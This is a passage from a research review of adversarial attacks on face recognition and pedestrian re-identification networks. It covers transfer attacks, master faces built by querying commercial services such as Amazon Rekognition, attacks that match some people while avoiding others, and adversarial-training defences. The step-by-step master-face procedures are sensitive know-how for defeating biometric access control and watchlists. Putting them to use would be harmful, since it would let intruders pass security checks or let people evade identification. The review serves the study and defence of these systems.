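Attacking the embedding did more damage than attacking the class scores when the network had not trained on the classes, but had no advantage when it had. The size of the advantage also depends on the network. On a more accurate pedestrian network, the embedding attack at 16 levels left 34.0% of top answers correct, only slightly fewer than the 37.1% left by the simplest class-score attack.

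The embedding attack also had no advantage on pedestrians at a limit of 2 levels. A likely reason is that a photograph's similarity to itself is at its maximum, where the slope is zero, so the first of only about two steps had little direction. An attacker can avoid this problem by reducing the similarity to a different photograph of the same person. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* calls such reference images "guides". In *FACESEC*, the gallery photograph served as the guide.

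*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) calls class-score attacks "inapplicable" to open-set tasks. That is too strong, since one such attack cut the pedestrian system's accuracy from 88.6% to 4.9%. Still, the missing class score handicaps the attacker and would make open-set systems look safer. This handicap cannot explain the gap in *FACESEC*, because Tong and colleagues gave each attacker the objective that suited the system.

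### Which networks are weak in the same places?

Zheng and colleagues also tested a transfer attack by computing altered pedestrian photographs on one architecture, ResNet-50, and submitting them to another, DenseNet-121. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 90.0% to 10.2%. They report this only for the embedding attack, so the result doesn't show whether targeting the embedding helps an attack transfer.

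Gong, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-Set Recognition*, compared transfer attacks with random search on face and pedestrian matching and found both tasks vulnerable. Their transfer attacks extend standard closed-set methods. Random search tries changes on the target itself and keeps the ones that help, so only the transfer results are evidence about whether networks share weaknesses.

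*RobFR*, the broadest comparison of networks, used each of its 15 networks in turn as the surrogate against the other 14, on pairs of LFW photographs, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels. Eight of the networks used the same loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, on different architectures. Five used the same architecture, IResNet50, with different losses.

Attacks transferred well within a family of architectures and among networks whose losses add a fixed angular margin between people, such as CosFace and ArcFace. Attacks made with FaceNet as the surrogate transferred least well, but FaceNet differs from most of the other networks in both architecture and loss, so either could be the reason. Tong and colleagues found that an attacker on an open-set system usually gained more from sharing its architecture than its training data. *RobFR* did not vary the training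 data separately.

*RobFR* concludes that architecture affects robustness more than the loss does. Its full-knowledge results support this for dodging but not for impersonation. The table shows the range of median changes that the strongest attack needed, measured as the root mean square over all pixels.

| What varied | Dodging (brightness levels) | Impersonation (brightness levels) |
|---|---|---|
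| Architecture (8 networks, same loss) | 0.59 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Loss (5 networks, same architecture) | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

Impersonation required a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, yet the team found it harder overall. Photographs computed on four public networks succeeded at dodging Microsoft's commercial service 76.7% of the time, but at impersonation only 65.0% of the time. This gap is consistent with the geometry of the decision rules, because a slight error in the surrogate's direction hurts impersonation more than dodging.

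The team also mapped which parts of a face each network relied on, and found that these differed between networks even for the same photograph. Object classifiers tend to rely on more similar parts of an image. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) concludes that an attack tends to destroy the features the surrogate relies on, which may not be the ones the target relies on. Face networks may therefore share fewer weaknesses than their common task suggests, at least for simple attacks.

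### Transfer rates since 2025

Newer attacks are designed not to rely on the quirks of one surrogate. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024, published at CVPR 2025), Zhou, Yin and colleagues trained more versions of the surrogate on another face collection, some from its public weights and some from scratch. They saved snapshots throughout training and looked for a single change to the image that fooled all of them. They also disturbed the snapshots' internal features to make the snapshots harder to fool.

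The impersonation tests used LFW, four public networks, a perturbation limit of 10 brightness levels and thresholds set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Each cell lists the success rates of a simple attack on the surrogate alone, the best earlier method in the comparison and the new method, in that order.

| Surrogate | Target IR152 (%) | Target IRSE50 (%) | Target FaceNet (%) | Target MobileFace (%) |
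|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 29 / 55 / 99 | 9 / 26 / 90 | 6 / 24 / 96 |
| IRSE50 | 32 / 60 / 74 | – | 16 / 48 / 90 | 79 / 98 / 98 |
| FaceNet | 8 / 29 / 43 | 13 / 45 / 65 | – | 5 / 31 / 57 |
| MobileFace | 5 / 18 / 68 | 73 / 97 / 98 | 8 / 33 / 91 | – |

Across the twelve pairs, the average success rate was 24% for the simple attack, 47% for the best earlier methods, and 81% for the new method. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of sharper celebrity portraits, the new method averaged 76%.

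The targets were the same throughout, so a low transfer rate can reflect a weak attack as much as a resistant target. From MobileFace to FaceNet, the simple attack succeeded 7.5% of the time. Adding two fully trained versions of the surrogate raised this to 33.6%, adding the snapshots raised it to 67.9%, and the full method reached 90.8%. *FACESEC* used older attacks, and the gap it found between the settings might be different with these newer ones. Zhou and colleagues tested only verification, so their results don't show how much the attacks would affect closed-set classifiers.

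Transfer rates also depend on direction. The new method succeeded 91% of the time when attacks built on MobileFace were used against FaceNet, but only 57% of the time in the opposite direction. If transfer depended only on weaknesses the two networks share, these rates should be closer. Part of the gap could come from differences in how far each network's threshold lies from ordinary scores. As in *RobFR*, FaceNet was the poorest surrogate, yet it was an easy target.

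*Adv-TGD* (2026) and *DiffAttack* (2026) each used three surrogates to attack an unseen fourth network. Both alter a photograph's representation inside an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, and *DiffAttack* aims to bring the embedding close to the target person's on all three surrogates. In *Adv-TGD*'s tests, unaltered photographs matched the target person 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% on MobileFace with CelebA-HQ. The expected rate is about 0.1% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Success rates from such a test include these chance matches, so a fair comparison with Zhou and colleagues' figures has to allow for them.

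Printed attacks can also transfer between models. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead dodging patch meant to work for many wearers. They tuned it with about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace network, using only the similarity scores it returned. The patch also worked against a FaceNet network that they had not used in the design.

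### Do the networks learn the same map of faces?

Separately trained networks give the same face quite different coordinates, but they can arrange faces relative to one another in much the same way. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ten networks that differed in architecture, loss or training data. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the system accepted 96% of genuine pairs when both photographs went through the same network. With a different network for each photograph, it accepted 91% after a rotation of one set of embeddings and 95% after a more flexible linear transformation.

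Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found the same with newer networks. They compared embeddings from an ArcFace and an AdaFace network that had the same type of architecture but were trained on different collections. On LFW, a rotation fitted on other people raised the share of accepted genuine pairs from 0.8% to 96.7%, again at 1 in 100, so the match carried over to new faces. On CFP, a collection of celebrity photographs, the share reached only 68.4%.

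Neither study attacked anything, and there is a limit to what a common layout can explain. Suppose that the target's embedding were an exact rotation R of the surrogate's for every possible image:

f_target(x) = R f_surrogate(x)

Several of the simple attacks in Zhou and colleagues' tests transferred from the surrogate to the target less than 10% of the time. If the two networks' embeddings differed only by a rotation, both networks would give every pair of images the same similarity score, because rotations preserve angles. At equal thresholds, any attack that worked on the surrogate would then work on the target. The networks' scores must therefore match much more closely for ordinary photographs than for altered ones.

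Kim and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit the agreement between models about ordinary photographs. The attacker submits up to 100 ordinary faces and receives a similarity score for each, uses these scores to estimate where the enrolled person would lie in the surrogate's embedding space, and generates a face for that position. The generated face often looks unlike the person it matches. The attack's high success rates at strict thresholds depended on these scores as well as on transfer.

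The surrogate was a ResNet-100 network trained on Glint360K, which derives from the MS-Celeb-1M collection. These are the results on LFW at a false match rate of one in a million:

| Target | Architecture | Training data | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoFR | ResNet-100 | Derived from MS-Celeb-1M | 89.3 |
| SphereFace-R | ResNet-100 | Derived from MS-Celeb-1M | 84.9 |
| ViT-KPRPE | Vision transformer | WebFace12M | 32.6 |
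| The surrogate itself | ResNet-100 | Derived from MS-Celeb-1M | 76.8 |

We would expect this pattern if overlapping data and similar architectures produce similar layouts. But ViT-KPRPE differs from the surrogate in architecture, loss and data, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop to 32.6%. Two targets were also easier to fool than the surrogate, which Kim and colleagues attribute to how unevenly those networks spread out their templates.

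Another result supports the role of the layout more directly. When Kim and colleagues attacked a ResNet-100 network trained to give similarity scores that differ from those of public networks, the success rate fell to 0.13%.

### Does retraining a network break the link?

*FACESEC* used unaltered public networks as its open-set systems and retrained versions of those networks as its closed-set systems. If the public networks shared weaknesses and retraining removed some of them, attacks would transfer better between the open-set systems than between the closed-set ones, even if the two decision rules were equally vulnerable.

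In *FACESEC*, digital noise transferred about equally well in the closed-set and open-set settings when each used one surrogate, which counts against the idea that retraining removes common weaknesses in general. Overlapping data cannot fully explain transfer either, because wearable attacks transferred poorly between closed-set networks of different architectures even though all the networks shared their retraining photographs. Retrained networks can also remain closely related if they start from the same weights, which may be why attacks transferred so well between closed-set networks of the same architecture.

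Zhou and colleagues' comparison with an older attack gives the idea some support. The older attack also uses snapshots of the surrogate, but gets them only by training it further from its public weights. With MobileFace as the surrogate, it succeeded against IRSE50 19.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the simple attack on the unchanged network. The further training may have removed weaknesses the two networks shared. Against FaceNet, however, the older attack did better than the simple one, at 15.7% compared with 7.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the older attack's poor results to its use of one randomly chosen snapshot at each step and its lack of versions trained from scratch. The older attack changed only the surrogate, whereas *FACESEC* retrained both the surrogate and the target.

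The new final layer may also be a cause. A closed-set attack aims at class scores, which depend on class vectors that the surrogate and target learn separately, whereas an open-set attack aims at a photograph, which each network can place in its own embedding space. A change that crosses the surrogate's boundary between two people may therefore not cross the target's, even if it moves the embedding in the same way in both networks.

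None of these studies isolates the effect of overlapping training data or of retraining, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of surrogates and targets to future work. That comparison would need to vary architecture, loss and training data one at a time. To test retraining, researchers could attack each pair of networks before and after training them on the same 100 people, aim at the embedding both times, and measure how far the target's embedding moves. This would separate the effect of retraining on the network from the effects of the new final layer and the decision rule on the success rate.

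## How does the number of enrolled people change the attacker's chances?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker wanted to match or avoid matching a single template. Open-set identification compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, and the effect of adding people depends on the attacker's aim.

An attacker who wants to match one named person must reach the threshold against that person's template and score higher against it than against any other. New enrolments leave that template unchanged, so at a fixed threshold they only add templates that might score higher. An attacker who is content to match anyone, such as an intruder at an office door that opens for every employee, gains a possible match with each new employee. An attacker who wants to match no one, such as a wanted person walking past a camera, must avoid matching both their own template and, by chance, anyone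 else's, because a match to the wrong person still sets off the alarm.

### Chance matches in a large gallery

Suppose that a stranger's photograph matches any one enrolled person with a probability equal to the false match rate. It fails to match that person with probability 1 − FMR. If the N comparisons in a search are independent, it fails to match all of them with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, so

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

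The table gives the FPIR, the share of strangers' searches that return a match. The FPIR is close to N × FMR as long as N × FMR is far below 1.

| False match rate | 1,000 enrolled | 10,000 enrolled | 1,000,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

An FMR of 1 in 10,000 may be reasonable for a phone with one owner, but with 10,000 people enrolled it would make the system useless for spotting strangers. It would also make dodging harder. If an altered photograph no longer matches the person it shows but otherwise behaves like a random stranger's, it still has a 63% chance of matching someone else in the gallery.

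To keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows, an operator has to lower the FMR roughly in proportion. An FPIR of 1% requires an FMR of about 1 in a million for 10,000 people and 1 in 100 million for a million people. Lowering the FMR means raising the threshold, by 0.07 for each tenfold reduction according to the ArcFace figures from Rosberg and colleagues. A higher threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

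| Attacker's aim | Larger gallery, same threshold | Larger gallery, threshold raised to keep the FPIR constant |
|---|---|---|
| Match one named person | Slightly harder, with more rivals to outrank | Harder, because the score must also be higher |
| Match anyone enrolled | Easier | About the same for a random stranger |
| Match no one | Harder, with more chance matches | Easier, because the attacker's own template is easier to escape |

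### Why the comparisons are not independent

All N comparisons in a search use the same probe, and some faces resemble many others. Biometrics researchers call people who easily pass for others "wolves" and people who are easy to impersonate "lambs".

Suppose one stranger in ten has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other nine never match anyone. The average FMR is still 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 people enrolled, nearly every search for a stranger in the first group returns a match and no other search does, so the FPIR is 10% instead of the 63% the formula gives. The formula overstates how many strangers falsely match someone, but it understates the risk for the first group, which is close to 100%. An attacker who wants to match any enrolled person would try to present a face from that group.

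The make-up of the gallery can also cause the opposite error. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy depends mainly on the number of enrolled people from the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate and hardly affects searches for women. If a developer measures the FMR on random pairs of people, many pairs will be a man and a woman, who rarely match. The formula then predicts too few false matches for a man in a gallery of mostly men.

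### Lookalikes in photo lineups

Argueta and colleagues wanted to know what happens when police search a gallery for a culprit who isn't in it. The search still returns the most similar person in the gallery. Police may then show a witness a lineup containing that person's photograph and those of five "fillers", people they know to be innocent.

The researchers built galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police mugshots of Black men. For each of eight men who played the culprit, an ArcFace network found the most similar other man in each gallery. The average similarity between culprit and lookalike was 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest. The last figure is above the threshold of 0.38 that Rosberg and colleagues list for ArcFace at an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

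To create witnesses, the team had 104 students study photographs of each culprit by sorting them from photographs of other men. After a short break, the students saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. These are the results for lineups in which the culprit was missing:

| Gallery that supplied the lookalike | Chose the lookalike (%) | Correctly chose no one (%) |
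|---|---|---|
| 500 photographs | 8 | 59 |
| 5,000 photographs | 9 | 56 |
| 24,000 photographs | 20 | 38 |

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked somebody rated their confidence at 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant.

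Gallery size may not be the only cause of the jump at 24,000. A tenfold increase from 500 to 5,000 photographs raised the lookalikes' similarity by 0.07, but the less than fivefold increase to 24,000 raised it by 0.16. The largest gallery came from a later release of the mugshot collection, and the team replaced two of the six culprits before testing it. With so few culprits, one or two very close lookalikes could also shift the average considerably. Earlier studies that Argueta and colleagues review also found that strangers' top scores rise as galleries grow, so the general trend is less doubtful. Real galleries can be far larger. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

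An attacker could exploit the same effect, though nobody in this study tried to fool the system. A larger gallery is more likely to include someone who already looks like the attacker, and the attacker can pass for that person with a smaller change to the image.

### Master faces

A master face is an image designed to match many people at once, so that an attacker can try it on a system without knowing who is enrolled. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, made theirs with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Their program repeated three steps 1,000 times:

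1. Generate 22 faces from 22 lists of numbers.
2. Compare each face with every photograph in a collection and average its similarity scores.
3. Use an evolutionary algorithm, which favours the lists that scored best, to choose 22 new ones.

This took less than a day on an ordinary computer. The resulting faces matched 6% to 35% of enrolled people, depending on the network and the photographs. However, the thresholds were so lax that an ordinary stranger would have matched 1% to 3% of them. On LFW, the face designed on that collection worked against two of the four networks tested: the one used to design it and another trained partly on the same training photographs.

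A year later, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) ran a stricter test in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*. They attacked FaceNet and SphereFace at an FMR of about 1 in 1,000, and a third network, Dlib, at its recommended threshold. A single master face matched 17% to 22% of people whose photographs were not used to design it. The team then built sets of nine faces, designing each new face to match people the earlier ones had missed. These sets matched 44% of the 5,749 people in LFW on FaceNet and SphereFace, and 64% on Dlib. The nine-face test was easier for the attacker, because the team designed and tested the sets on the same people. In both tests, the team designed the faces using the network it was attacking.

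One face can match so many people at these thresholds only because people are spread unevenly through the embedding space. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, suggest that master faces lie in dense areas, where a network has placed many people close together. Shmelkin and colleagues noticed that their master faces tended to look old. They suggest that older white men vary less in LFW than younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

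*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the method to newer networks, a more racially diverse collection and 3D face recognition. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues tested whether the published master faces worked on networks they weren't designed for. They tried the faces from 2020 and 2021 on six networks introduced between 2019 and 2021, using all of LFW and two other collections.

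At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people. An ordinary stranger's face would match about 0.1%. The master faces did no better on LFW, although their designers had used large parts of it. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that a master face threatens only the network on which it was designed.

They also calculated what share of people one face could match if a network separated everyone perfectly, and found that it becomes negligible in the high-dimensional spaces that real systems use. This is weaker evidence than their experiment because they solved the problem only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to 512, and because assuming perfect separation rules out the dense areas that master faces exploit.

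The experiment left an important case open. Terhörst and colleagues tried old master faces on newer networks but did not design any new ones.

### "Casting the Net!"

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed master faces for recent networks. Their attacker has 5, 10 or 30 attempts, learns only whether each one succeeds, and knows nothing about the enrolled person. But many companies rent face recognition from a commercial service such as Amazon Rekognition instead of building their own, and often say so publicly. The attacker can therefore rent the same service and submit pairs of their own photographs to get similarity scores.

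These scores reveal how the service arranges faces, even though it never discloses an embedding. Let A be a matrix whose columns are the hidden embeddings of the attacker's reference photographs, and S the table of cosine similarities between them. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker fills in S from the service's scores. Since S = AᵀA, standard algebra yields a matrix L with LᵀL = S, and L equals RA for some unknown rotation R. The attacker now has every embedding except for a rotation that applies to all of them.
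2. By comparing other people's photographs with the reference set, the attacker places them in the same rotated space. Paik and colleagues used one photograph of each of 93,431 people.
3. A clustering algorithm proposes ten times as many points as the attacker has attempts. The attacker then selects points one by one, each time choosing the one that adds the most people not yet within reach. The unknown rotation makes no difference because it preserves every angle.
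4. For each selected point, the attacker generates a face whose embedding lies close to it, using a method that reconstructs faces from similarity scores.

For Amazon's service, the queries cost about $100. Once the attacker has paid this, they can design as many master faces as they like.

Paik and colleagues set thresholds for FMRs of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They tested the faces on LFW and on 10,572 people from CASIA-WebFace, and compared them with randomly chosen faces. The table below gives some of their results for five attempts on CASIA-WebFace. "Coverage" is the share of people whom at least one of the five faces matched. The last two columns come from their formula for identification, 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, where ρ is the coverage.

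| Network | FMR | Five faces | Coverage (%) | Chance of matching anyone among 100 (%) | Among 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | Random | 0.055 | 5 | 42 |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | Master | 0.445 | 36 | 99 |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 100,000 | Random | 0.010 | 1 | 10 |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 100,000 | Master | 0.040 | 4 | 33 |
| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | Random | 0.055 | 5 | 42 |
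| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | Master | 0.158 | 15 | 79 |
| Amazon | 1 in 100,000 | Random | 0.008 | 1 | 8 |
| Amazon | 1 in 100,000 | Master | 0.014 | 1 | 13 |

An attacker who must match one particular person still has a poor chance. Even 30 master faces matched only 1% of people on Amazon's service at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. But a large gallery makes even small coverage a serious risk when the attacker can match anyone enrolled. Raising the threshold reduces that risk, but master faces still do better than random faces. With 1,000 people enrolled and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, five master faces have a 33% chance of matching someone on ElasticFace, compared with 10% for random faces.

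The figures for 100 and 1,000 people are calculations, because Paik and colleagues did not test an identification system. The independence assumption is more plausible here than for the FPIR, because the probes are fixed and only the enrolled people vary. The assumption could still fail for a gallery of relatives or for a workforce that differs from the test collection.

Across all the networks and settings, master faces covered 1.6 to 9.5 times as many people as random ones. The ratios at the strictest FMR are the least certain. A coverage of 0.014% in CASIA-WebFace corresponds to one or two people, and the highest ratio comes from master faces covering 0.076% of people in LFW and random faces covering 0.008%. The team submitted image files directly, so the results leave out the camera and any check that a live person is present.

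Paik and colleagues designed master faces on a recent ArcFace network and tried them, without any queries, on the other networks. On ElasticFace, five of these faces matched 0.171% of people in CASIA-WebFace at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. This is three times the rate for random faces, though well below the 0.445% for faces designed using queries. The result bears on Terhörst and colleagues' conclusion because it shows that master faces can transfer to a network the attacker has never used.

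The benefit of the queries is less clear on Amazon's service. With five attempts on CASIA-WebFace, the faces from the ArcFace network did slightly better (0.189%) than those designed for Amazon (0.158%). With 30 attempts, the faces designed for Amazon matched nearly twice as many people. Paik and colleagues had to guess how Amazon's confidence scores relate to cosine similarity, and they think errors in that guess weakened the attack.

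### Matching some people and avoiding others

An intruder may want to pass for any employee without resembling anyone on a list of banned visitors. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023) call this a DodgePersonation attack in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*. The attacker chooses a match set and a dodge set of people, then looks for one or more images that together match as many people as possible in the first and as few as possible in the second. Ordinary dodging is the special case with an empty match set and only the attacker in the dodge set. A master face attack has a very large match set and an empty dodge set.

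The team attacked FaceNet with full knowledge of the network. Their program divided the match set into clusters and searched the embedding space for a point near each cluster but far from the dodge set. It then altered a photograph of Albert Einstein until its embedding came close to that point. Repeating this for ten clusters gave ten photographs that all still looked like Einstein. These are the average results, with one photograph of each person in the sets:

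| People to match | People to avoid | Matched as intended (%) | Matched by mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 65 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | about 51 | about 43 |

In the first row, 5% amounts to about 129 people. If all of them were on a watchlist, matching any one of them would raise the alarm. Ten random faces would match only about 25 people at the false match rate Nazari and colleagues aimed for, 1 in 1,000. The points themselves matched just 0.13% of the people to be avoided, so most of the mistakes arose when the program turned points into photographs.

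As the number of people to match and the number to avoid grow, it becomes harder to find places in the embedding space that are close to one group and far from the other. In a test with 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, the program initially matched 55% of the first group and 30% of the second. Adding a safety margin, which required the program to keep 3% further away from the people to be avoided, cut mistaken matches to 3% but also reduced intended matches to 42%.

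Nazari and colleagues also made ordinary master faces. Nine of them matched up to 58.5% of the people in LFW, compared with 44% for Shmelkin and colleagues' nine on the same kind of network. But when Paik and colleagues attacked their recent ArcFace network with full knowledge of it, ten faces matched only 5% to 7% of people at the same nominal FMR. Poor transfer may therefore not be the only reason the early master faces were weak on newer networks. Newer networks also seem to have fewer dense areas to exploit.

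The thresholds may explain part of this difference. Nazari and colleagues set theirs using 1,100 pairs of different people. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, only about one of those pairs is allowed to match, so a single unusual pair can shift the threshold noticeably.

### Several photographs of each person

A system may store several photographs of each person and use the highest score, so a dodger must score below the threshold against every one of them. If an attack escapes each photograph with probability q and these escapes are independent, it escapes all m photographs with probability qᵐ. In *FACESEC*, eyeglasses designed on another network dodged open-set FaceNet 54% of the time with one gallery photograph. With three photographs, this would fall to 16% if the escapes were independent, but stay at 54% if an attack that escaped one photograph always escaped the others. The true figure is probably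 in between, because photographs of one person have similar embeddings. Nazari and colleagues left the effect of other photographs of the same person to future work.

Extra photographs also give strangers more chances to match. With N people and m photographs of each, the FPIR would rise to 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺᵐ if all the comparisons were independent. With 1,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, going from one photograph per person to five would raise it from 1.0% to 4.9%. The real increase should be smaller, since a stranger who doesn't match one photograph of a person is less likely to match another.

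Terhörst and colleagues' results on this effect are mixed. Two of their collections have about 13 photographs per person. At an FMR of 1 in 100, the master faces from 2020 matched about 0.3% of the photographs in one of these collections but 1.4% to 1.6% of the people. In the other, they matched a slightly smaller share of people than of photographs.

An operator can store one average template per person, which avoids the extra comparisons, or keep all the photographs and raise the threshold. At the rate in Rosberg and colleagues' figures, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.05 to offset a fivefold increase in chance matches. The extra photographs would then make dodging harder only if they raised the dodger's highest score by more than that.

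## Do defences learned on known people protect strangers?

Storing more photographs or moving the threshold does not make the network itself harder to disturb. A developer can try to do that too, usually by training the network on attacked photographs, but an open-set system will later be used on people who were not in those photographs. Tests on faces suggest that protection against faint digital noise carries over to new people but greatly reduces accuracy. Protection against a new kind of attack is harder to achieve, even for people the network has trained on.

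### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the network's loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging version of each photograph. *RobFR* writes this for face recognition as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over ω and W: (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W) : no pixel of ηᵢ exceeds ε }

Here ω stands for the network's internal weights, W for the class vectors of the people in the training data, and ηᵢ for the change to photograph xᵢ of person yᵢ. In practice the developer alternates between two steps:

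1. Attack the current network to find a small change that raises the loss on each training photograph.
2. Adjust ω and W to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

For an open-set system, the developer then discards W and keeps only f, the part that produces embeddings.

The formula covers only images very close to the training photographs. A network can do well on it by keeping those people's embeddings steady, even if a small change to a new face still moves its embedding a long way. The network may instead learn to ignore noise in general, which would protect strangers too. Only an experiment can show which happens.

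The loss also doesn't measure what a threshold system checks. It depends on how far the correct class's score stays ahead of the others, not on how far the embedding has moved from a template. In the worked example with two people, fooling the classifier took a 29.7° rotation of the embedding, while dodging a threshold of 0.50 took only 14.4°. If adversarial training limited every attack to a 20° rotation, an attacker could still dodge that threshold but could no longer fool the classifier.

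### New objects on familiar faces

A defence called DOA (defence against occlusion attacks) trains the system on patches instead of faint noise, which is a poor model of a sticker or a pair of glasses. For each training photograph, the software chooses a good place to attack from a set of possible rectangles and fills that rectangle with an adversarial pattern. Tong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which DOA improved the robustness of a closed-set VGGFace system to adversarial eyeglasses by 80%.

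They then retrained all five of their closed-set systems with DOA and ran dodging attacks with eyeglasses, stickers and face masks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five. The retrained VGGFace correctly identified more than 70% of people wearing eyeglasses or stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. For FaceNet, retraining cut the success of masks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against eyeglasses and stickers.

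The closed-set systems were trained on the same 100 people whose photographs the team attacked, so these failures came from a change in the object on the face, not from unfamiliar people. Tong and colleagues did not retrain the open-set networks with DOA, so their results don't show how much of its protection would extend to new people.

### Rejecting unknown classes under attack

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) tested new classes directly in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, using photographs of objects and house numbers instead of faces. In one experiment they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and left the other four out of both the training data and the list of possible answers. The network had to name the known objects and reject the rest, using an OpenMax layer like the one in Rozsa and colleagues' experiment.

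The table gives results from their CIFAR-10 tests. The last column shows the chance that the network gives a known image a higher familiarity score than an unknown one, the same measure Enevoldsen and colleagues used.

| Condition | Known objects named correctly (%) | Known image ranked above unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7 | 83.7 |
| Attack, no defence | 8.6 | 45.9 |
| Attack, adversarial training | 69.9 | 66.1 |
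| Attack, Shao and colleagues' method | 72.8 | 69.6 |

The attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy on known objects by 84 points. Adversarial training recovered 73% of that loss, but only 53% of the loss in the network's ability to tell known objects from unknown ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that defences trained on known classes "do not generalize well to open-set samples". The figures support this, although adversarial training still helped a good deal.

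Their explanation is that a classifier keeps only the information it needs to separate its training classes. Their own method therefore gives the network two extra tasks. One part of the network reconstructs the clean original from the embedding of an attacked image, and another uses the same embedding to predict whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both tasks need details that the classifier alone could discard. The method also adds layers that smooth out noise inside the network. Together, these changes raised the recovered share from 53% to 63%, a modest gain for the added complexity.

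A harder test used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known classes and took the unknown images from other collections. When the unknowns were cropped ImageNet photographs, a combined score for naming known images and rejecting unknown ones fell from 79 to 5 under attack. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 35, and the new method raised it to 47.

Even these figures may overstate how well the defences work. The many-step attack had only five steps, compared with 40 in *FACESEC*. On unknown images, it pushed the network away from its original answer, whereas Enevoldsen and colleagues' highly effective attack made such images look familiar. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), added tests on the larger ImageNet collection but attacked unknown images in the same way as before.

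Rejecting an unknown kind of object is also a different task from comparing two photographs of a stranger. A verification system needs an embedding that changes little when somebody tampers with the picture, but it doesn't need to detect that a traveller was missing from its training data.

### Adversarial training on thousands of faces

The defence tests in *RobFR* come closer to answering this question. *RobFR* trained face networks on CASIA-WebFace, which has more than 10,000 people, and attacked them on pairs of photographs from LFW. A few people may appear in both collections, but probably too few to affect a median. During training, the attack took nine steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels in total.

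The next table shows the median change that a full-knowledge attack needed. The two middle columns are for attacks that cap the change to each pixel. The last column gives the root mean square change over all pixels, for the strongest attack in the benchmark. The first row covers the 15 undefended networks.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Dodging, cap per pixel | Impersonation, cap per pixel | Dodging, root mean square |
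|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2–99.7 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
| Adversarial training with the ArcFace loss | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |

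A dodger needed roughly six to ten times as much change to evade an adversarially trained network as to evade an undefended one. More than half of the LFW pairs would have withstood this attack at the 8-level limit that Tong and colleagues used. So defences learned on known people do give strangers some protection.

The result looks better than Shao and colleagues' partly because the two measure different things. The number of classes may also matter, because a network that has to stay stable for thousands of faces can rely less on the peculiarities of each one than a network with six kinds of object. Measuring how much protection is lost on new people would require attacking the same defended network on both its training people and new people, using the same verification task, and neither experiment did this.

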